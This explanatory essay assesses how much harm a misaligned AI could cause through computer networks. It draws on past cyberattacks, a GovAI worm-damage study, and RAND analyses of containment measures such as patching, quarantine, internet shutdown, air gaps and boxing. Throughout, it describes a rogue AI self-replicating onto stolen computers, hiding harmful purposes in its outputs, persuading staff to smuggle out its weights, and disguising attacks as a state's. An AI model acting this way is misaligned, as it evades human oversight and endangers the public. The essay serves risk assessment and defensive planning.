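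A program can infect millions of computers without hurting anyone, as Conficker did. Several more things have to happen before people get hurt:

1. The program does something harmful, such as erasing files or sending commands to a machine. Security researchers call this part of it the payload.
2. An organization can no longer provide a service, or shuts the service down as a precaution.
3. The people who depend on the service run out of alternatives, such as generators, stored water, cash and paper records.
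4. Nobody restores the service in time.

The second step often happens by choice. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline in November 2026 after a serious cyber incident, which disrupted access for millions of people.

A payload can run within seconds and a service may fail within hours, but backups can last for days. If a hospital has four days of generator fuel, a ten-hour blackout uses up some of it, while a two-week blackout leaves the hospital without power for ten days unless somebody delivers more. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long repairs take, and much less on whether the program spread in ten minutes or ten hours.

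An attacker can also choose when the damage starts. Halstead and Righetti point out that a worm could hold back its payload until it had infected many systems, which would leave defenders less time to react but make the worm harder to write. An AI could therefore take twenty months to get a program onto a million computers and then erase them all in the same minute, if nobody had found the program by then.

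### Attacks that reached physical systems

In 2023 Lee asked a cybersecurity expert to name the most important recent hacks that affected physical facilities. Understanding AI lists the three the expert chose.

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2010 | About four years | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Several months |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | At least six months | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
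| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | About a week | Stopped a major fuel pipeline | Five days |

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Its payload activated only when it found the Siemens control systems used at that one plant. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB drive. Halstead and Righetti, who attribute Stuxnet to the US and Israel, cite estimates of $3 million to $20 million for writing the worm and $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole operation. The larger figure includes spying and building copies of the centrifuges to test the worm on.

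The attackers in Ukraine got into three electricity companies through emails with infected attachments, then spent months learning how the control systems worked. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers remotely. They tried to slow repairs by erasing computers, disabling equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, and flooding a call center with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours, but the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months.

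Colonial Pipeline's attackers were criminals who got in with a stolen password and demanded a ransom. They hit the company's business computers, including billing, and Colonial itself shut down the pipeline. Some states briefly ran short of gasoline.

A 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover probably did more economic damage than any of these. The company stopped making cars for about five weeks, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across some 5,000 organizations, including suppliers and dealers.

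The attack on Poland that December was closer to what people fear from an AI, because it hit many sites at once. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes coordinated attacks on wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The attackers damaged control units and left operators unable to monitor or control some sites, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. But the wind and solar farms kept producing electricity and the heat stayed on. In August, after an investigation that took more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant in December, through a private mobile data network.

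Other attacks in 2026 did interrupt power. *Small power plant, major warning* (Jurcová, 2026) reports that hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days without affecting the national grid. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributes a blackout in Caracas on January 3 to hackers who manipulated grid controls during the US raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The hackers were supporting soldiers who were already on their way.

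### What WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

NotPetya and WannaCry, the two large worms of 2017, had no physical targets but did far more economic damage than the attacks in the table. Halstead and Righetti's rough estimates are about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion for WannaCry, though they consider anything up to $4 billion credible for WannaCry.

The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. They counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight infected companies outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion, about 80 percent of the total, at businesses further down their supply chains. The total may be too high, because competitors picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of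 its annual output, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. Halstead and Righetti cite cost estimates of £5.9 million for lost hospital activity and £92 million for the health service as a whole. Saira Ghafur and colleagues, whose study produced the lower figure, found fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no increase in deaths, though they noted that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

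The largest sudden failure of computers was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, 37 times as many as WannaCry infected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the machines could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Nearly all the machines were working again after about ten days. Allianz Commercial (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Parametrix that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

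An attacker who took over an update system like CrowdStrike's could erase disks instead of crashing computers, and would not need a worm to spread the damage. The NotPetya attack also started from a software update. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was milder than such an attack would be, because the data survived, the fix was known within hours and nobody was trying to stop the repairs.

### The GovAI study

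Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) research group, studied worms that erase, encrypt or corrupt data. They regard writing elite exploits as the main obstacle to building such a worm, and they asked how much more damage these worms would do if AI enabled many more people to write those exploits.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, the chance of a major worm in a given year is

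pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could build such a worm, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it. If *D* is the damage one worm would do, the expected damage from the first major worm is

E = (1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × D

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together each class's chance of not attacking. For example, if criminals had a 10 percent chance of launching a worm in a given year and states had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one worm would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 percent. With damage of $20 billion per worm, the expected damage would be $2.9 billion a year.

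Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters responded in the summer of 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters responded the following winter. Both groups thought writing an elite exploit was much harder than the rest of the work, but they disagreed about who could do it. The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 1 percent chance of succeeding within a year, while the median superforecaster gave the team a 25 percent chance.

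The first survey also asked people to suppose that an open-weight AI model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit within three months.

| Median forecast for 2026 | No further AI progress | Wider AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
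| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The forecasts of damage without further AI progress are about ten times what the historical record implies. Halstead and Righetti call these forecasts implausible and trust their own model more. In that model, more widespread help from AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

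The model may understate the effect of AI on lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 8 percent of professional lone hackers could do the rest of the work if they had an exploit. If a quarter of all professional lone hackers could write an exploit, and the two abilities were independent, 2 percent could build the whole worm. The respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2 percent would be 200 to 2,000 people. But the model assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, so it treats the 2 percent as the chance that all of them could build the worm, with a 98 percent chance that none could. Halstead and Righetti say that the number of attackers should probably have been a separate part of the model.

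Their worst case of about $100 billion is their own estimate for 2017 and did not come from the survey. They compared four calculations:

| Calculation | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses 0.5 percent of its output, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| A worm destroys 5 percent of the world's computers | $25 billion |
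| Three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, with 30 to 73 million infected computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third calculation mistakenly gives $25 billion as the cost of 100 million destroyed computers at $500 each, which comes to $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti reject the highest figures because a worm's growth would level off and defenders would respond. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, since a company that has lost 10 percent of its computers may already have had to close. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The top of that range is a little over 0.1 percent of annual world output.

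The survey ended before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected AI to give lone hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029; the main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative". An earlier Claude model turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. None of the exploits Halstead and Righetti reviewed met their full definition of an elite exploit, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would give hackers the help described in the survey.

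The study is about people who use AI to write worms, and it leaves out physical damage, harm to health and worms that change their own code. A misaligned superintelligence could release several worms at once, rewrite them as defenders responded and combine them with other attacks, so the $100 billion estimate is not an upper limit on the harm it could cause.

### A nuisance, or many systems at once?

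Lee argued in 2023 that even if AI made attacks like his three examples 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would still be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

No other worm between 2009 and 2025 was as destructive as NotPetya, which is not on his list. With the same multipliers, there would be a hundred times as many such worms, or about six a year, each doing ten times the damage. Together they would cost about $600 billion a year, roughly half a percent of world output. "Nuisance" is too mild a word for that, but Lee is right that it would not threaten humanity's existence.

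His multiplication assumes the attacks happen separately. When one city loses power, crews and spare parts can come from other cities. If a hundred cities lost power on the same night, each would have to rely mostly on its own. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security policy, expects AI to let more attackers exploit flaws in perhaps hundreds of targets at once. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), he describes an attack that starts with a weak system and uses it to reach more important ones. Recovery would be slow or impossible, and responders would take more systems offline as a precaution.

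The outages of 2024 and 2025 support part of Brooking's argument. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of machines within an hour or so, and the attackers in Poland reached about 30 wind and solar sites in one day. There is less evidence that an attacker could prevent recovery. NotPetya came close at the shipping company Maersk, where it wiped almost all the servers that controlled access to the network. One in Ghana survived because a blackout had taken it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network in about ten days. An attacker who planned to prevent recovery would look for the backups first.

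Damaged equipment takes much longer to replace than data, and large transformers can take a year or more. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that burns out 50 generators in the northeastern US. It would leave 93 million people without power and could cost up to $1 trillion. The scenario is not evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack.

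The record of real attacks supports Lee. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 tried to hinder repairs, but crews restored it within hours. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. They also appear to have tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from damage, but a programming mistake made the attempt fail. Russia has skilled hackers, a strong motive and more than a decade of practice on Ukraine's grid, yet it relies on missiles and drones to cause long blackouts. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in December 2026, while Kyiv was without power because of such strikes, pro-Russian hackers took down the website residents used to follow the outages.

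The first year of much better AI hacking tools has not settled the dispute. Stevenson reports that criminals listed 7,561 organizations on their leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, around 40 percent more than a year earlier, while one count of data breaches fell by about 10 percent in the first half of the year. Stevenson quotes a security executive who called 2026 "a bad year, but not necessarily a more sophisticated one".

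All of these attackers were short of skilled labor, but a superintelligence would not be. Writing Stuxnet took dozens of person-years, by the highest estimates Halstead and Righetti cite. A thousand copies of an AI working at human speed could put in thirty person-years in eleven days. The copies would still have needed centrifuges to test the worm on and somebody to carry it into the plant. Power stations differ, so an attack that damages one may do nothing to the next. The past attacks are good evidence that people find it hard to damage many physical systems at once, but weaker evidence about an attacker that could study a thousand power stations at the same time.

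### From economic loss to mass death

Cyberattacks have probably killed people, but not many at a time. A patient in London died unexpectedly after a 2024 ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests, and the hospital found that a delayed result had contributed to the death. Claire McGlave and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

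A long blackout is the most obvious way for an attack on networks to kill large numbers of people. Electricity, water, fuel, communications and hospitals depend on one another. According to a 2018 US government study described by Skinner, a hospital with its power restored might still be unable to operate if it had no water. The study also found that nobody understood these connections well enough to know how long each service could run without electricity.

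Past blackouts give a rough idea of how many people might die. In April 2025 a technical failure cut almost all power in Spain and Portugal, but operators restored it within a day and few people died. In 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid, and some people waited almost a year for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about 0.09 percent of the population. That estimate includes people killed by the storm itself. If the same share of the 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario died, the total would be about 84,000.

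That many deaths would be among the worst disasters in American history, but it is about one in 100,000 of the world's population. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, so the death rate could be much higher if help could not arrive. To kill hundreds of millions of people this way, an attacker would have to wreck equipment across many countries and keep people from repairing it or bringing in supplies for weeks or months. No past attack has come close to this, and an AI that depended on the same grids would lose its own computers too.

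Hackers could also try to cause deadly industrial accidents. In 2017, hackers broke into a safety system designed to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down automatically and nobody was hurt. An explosion or gas release in a densely populated area could kill thousands of people, as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal did, but an attacker would have to cause many such accidents to threaten a whole country.

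Killing on a larger scale would take a weapon, such as a pathogen or nuclear missiles. RAND examined both when it studied how an AI could cause extinction. An AI could use the internet to hire a laboratory worker or deceive a government, so the disaster might still begin with network access. But stealing money or erasing computers would not shorten the laboratory work needed to produce a virus.

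## Could people stop a spreading AI in time?

How much damage an AI does through networks depends partly on how quickly people respond. They have to notice the attack, agree on what to do and then do it, and a spreading AI keeps making copies in the meantime. If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours and the response takes *T* hours, the number grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

until the AI runs short of computers to infect.

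Suppose people first notice the drug-research AI when it has 1,000 copies, and a million computers are vulnerable to it. The table shows how many copies there would be after various delays, using the logistic model, in which growth levels off.

| Delay | Doubling time of one hour | Doubling time of three days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 506,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 day | Nearly 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 week | 1 million | 5,000 |
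| 30 days | 1 million | 506,000 |

The one-hour figure is close to the pace of Palisade's demonstration, and the three-day figure is plausible for cheap home devices. At the three-day pace, waiting a week means losing about 4,000 more computers, while more than 99 percent of the vulnerable ones stay clean. At the one-hour pace, waiting a week means losing almost all of them, mostly in the first 15 hours, so a team that takes two days to respond would lose about as many computers as a team that takes nine.

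A fast outbreak is at least easy to notice, because it jams connections and makes the news. An AI that spreads slowly and hides its transfers might have far more than 1,000 copies before anyone notices it.

People have sometimes acted within hours. Network operators began blocking the Slammer worm in less than an hour, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. In both cases, the people who saw the problem had the authority to act on their own systems. A response that required several companies or governments to agree would probably take much longer.

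### Patching

A patch protects a computer only after somebody has found the flaw, written the fix and installed it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than the other two steps. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and security researchers access to its strongest models so they can find flaws before attackers do.

By November the project had produced 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that 5,276 flaws remained after duplicates and withdrawn entries were removed, according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed, or about 4 percent. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months,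 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes a widening gap, with findings rising by 11,813 and fixes by 15 between early September and early November.

The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Garrity himself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Some of the findings are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, checked 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six more were minor.

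There are not enough people to sort real software flaws from false alarms. By October, Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company now offers maintainers a scanner and lets them check the results themselves, which shifts the work to them but doesn't reduce it.

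Installing the fixes is slow too. Flaws that attackers are already known to be exploiting take a median of 87 days to patch, according to Moody's figures in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers are much quicker, with 71 percent of exploitation starting within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to findings from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

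Even an AI that doubled only every three days could spread faster than people patch their computers. The median patching time of 87 days allows 29 doublings, and 20 are enough to turn one copy into a million. Some computers would be patched sooner, leaving fewer for the AI to infect, but many would still be vulnerable when it reached them.

A single patch gives less protection against an AI that works out a new attack for each machine, as the Toronto worm did. Suppose a computer has ten weaknesses the AI could exploit, and its owner has a 90 percent chance of having fixed each one. If those chances are independent, owners will have fixed all ten on only 35 percent of such computers. Patching still helps, so the title of Page's (2026) article on the Toronto worm, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, overstates the problem a little. Each patch makes an attack more likely to fail, which lengthens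 the doubling time and gives people longer to respond.

### Does AI help the defenders as much?

The security expert Lee consulted in 2023 expected defenders to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and some companies now do. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also reported that the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. These are a developer's examples of its own product's success, and a released patch still has to reach customers' computers.

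Defenders have some advantages. A software company can spend as long as it likes looking for flaws in its own source code before releasing a program, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Automatic updates can cut the installation time from months to days. An AI that monitors a network could disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds, without waiting for a person to respond.

One way to use these advantages is to give defenders a powerful model first. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about a policy of giving vetted defenders four months with an unrestricted model before anyone could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would lower the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. If installing a patch takes 87 days, defenders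 would have only about five weeks of the four months to find the flaws and write the fixes.

A head start helps defenders less against a misaligned superintelligence, which might find flaws that no other model can. Automated defenses also do little to shorten the time people need to agree on a drastic step, unless somebody has authorized the software to take that step without asking.

### Cutting off networks and data centers

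An operator can contain an outbreak by disconnecting the infected part of a network. This requires knowing which part is infected and acting before copies get out, because disconnection works less well once a few have escaped. Like the Wuhan travel ban, a quarantine that blocked 80 percent of escaping copies would delay the spread by about a week if the number of copies doubled every three days, but by less than two and a half hours if it doubled every hour.

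Switching off a data center stops every copy of the AI inside it, however capable, as long as somebody can physically cut the power. This works best against a very large model, because few sites have enough chips to run one. The owner has to be willing to shut down every other customer's work too, which might include hospital records and bank payments.

The copies may also be in more than one building. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, so a rogue AI could quickly copy itself between servers it can access. Their developers could shut down the servers they rent or own, but that would not affect copies on stolen computers.

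Small models on home devices would be the hardest to switch off. Police have often disabled networks of hijacked devices by seizing the servers that send them instructions. A device that runs its own model does not need instructions from a server, so somebody would have to clean or unplug each one, and most owners would not know that theirs was infected.

Removing nearly all the copies would not be enough either. If people removed 99 percent of them but left the devices vulnerable, the remaining copies would need only 6.6 doublings to restore the original number. That takes about 20 days if the number doubles every three days, and less than seven hours if it doubles every hour. A copy split across 15 television boxes is more fragile, since unplugging one box stops it until it finds a replacement.

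### Shutting down the internet

If an AI had spread around the world, a government might consider shutting down the internet. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined this and two other extreme measures. He chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they would probably be a critical part of any response.

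Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks use a system called the border gateway protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably start reversing the change automatically.
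- **Disabling the name system.** The domain name system turns the name of a website into a numeric address. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Because other computers keep copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could keep using numeric addresses, so this measure might hinder people more than it hindered the AI.
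- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

None of these measures would remove the AI from computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, and organize the work without the internet. Vermeer expects the measures to have severe side effects, because industrial controls, banking, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces depend on the internet.

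A partial shutdown might still slow the spread of a large model. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and the main groups of undersea cables would disrupt most internet traffic. If only slow connections were left, sending a large model could take more than a day instead of half an hour, so the number of copies would double much more slowly. But the AI could still spread quickly inside a data center or a country with good local connections, and its existing copies could keep exchanging short text messages over almost any link.

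Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and a metal building without windows can reduce the field inside it tenfold. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

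Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other software. One program would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The defenders could give such a program whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal. But the program might need so much freedom to win that it would be hard to control. He thinks software of this kind is more likely to work than the other two options, although it is still highly speculative.

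Overall, he finds that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. This supports people who worry about AI escaping, but it describes the worst case. He assumes the AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers, and no current system can survive without them.

### Air gaps around critical machinery

People can also protect the machines that could do the most harm with an air gap, which physically separates a computer or network from the internet so that an AI there cannot reach it. The expert quoted in Understanding AI recommends putting safety-critical systems on separate networks, with human workers in control on site. Lee would take similar care with military drones and perhaps give self-driving cars a manual override.

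An air gap limits the size of the harm, but it does not slow the AI's spread across other computers. It works before anyone has noticed an attack, so it does not depend on people stopping the AI in time. Workers matter as much as the air gap because they can operate the machinery by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015.

An air gap can fail when people carry files across it, as probably happened with Stuxnet. Updates and data have to cross somehow, and each crossing gives an attacker an opportunity. Companies are also tempted to give up air gaps because they are inconvenient. The owner of a hundred air-gapped wind farms would have to send staff to each one instead of adjusting them all from one office.

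Drawing on a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious version of this approach. It argues that such protection, if it worked, would also help against a superintelligence that obeyed a terrorist or a hostile state. Keeping one company's AI locked up would not help against an AI that somebody else had built.

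### Keeping a powerful AI offline

The idea of confining a powerful AI, which researchers call boxing, is older than today's models. In its simplest form, the AI runs on computers with no outside connection, and people read its answers on a screen.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that a mind running much faster than its captors could eventually give them helpful advice that would also set it free. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested a version of this worry by playing a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers, and both agreed to let him out. He later won one more game and lost two, but he did not publish the conversations, so it is hard to learn much from them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle" AI that would only answer questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

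AI companies sell internet access as a feature, because an agent that can search the web, send email and run programs is far more useful than one that can only answer questions. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to browse the web in 2023, and by 2025 several companies were selling agents that could operate a browser for their users. AI agents have also reached the internet from test environments that their developers believed were closed.

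Going back to offline confinement would slow a misaligned AI a great deal. The drug-research AI could not send its weights to another computer, break into a server or hire a courier. It could act outside the building only through people, and only as fast as they carried out its suggestions. Its owner could also stop it by cutting the power, without looking for copies elsewhere.

But confinement would not slow the AI's thinking, and it could not make the answers safe to use. The company wants drug designs, so somebody would eventually send one to an outside laboratory. If the AI had hidden a harmful purpose in the design, the air gap would not stop it. The AI could also write a program with a hidden flaw that the company later installed on its ordinary network, or persuade an employee to take a copy of its weights out of the building. The company could reduce these risks by checking every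 answer, but careful checking would take up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

Confining a model also protects only against that model. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to the internet, and a company that kept its best model offline would give up most of the sales that pay for it. Confinement therefore seems more practical for a short testing period than permanently, unless governments required it of every developer.

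### Published plans

SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) describes a report that found that few of the top AI laboratories had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. The report came from Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices at these companies.

Companies may have private plans, and one reason for secrecy is that an AI could read a published plan and prepare for it. But outsiders cannot easily check a secret plan, and the companies that rent out the servers cannot rehearse a plan they have not seen.

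The companies' published policies mostly cover who makes decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares these policies. At Google DeepMind, senior councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. A committee that meets the next morning may be quick enough if copies of an AI double every three days, but if they double every hour, someone on duty needs permission to act that night.

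Governments have begun to prepare, though little of the detail is public. China's emergency law divides the response to any disaster into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee has adopted the same four phases for AI emergencies, but that much of the technical work remains. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that restricting training is less relevant once a dangerous system exists. Governments would then have to know who has enough chips to run the system and be able to stop them.

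In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for better preparation for safeguard failures and severe cross-border incidents. Vermeer likewise recommends that countries coordinate before a crisis, because a government acting alone at short notice would have only poor options.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises suggest why agreement could take time. In one, participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. An AI that disguised its attack as a hostile government's could delay that step, and might start a conflict between the countries that needed to cooperate.
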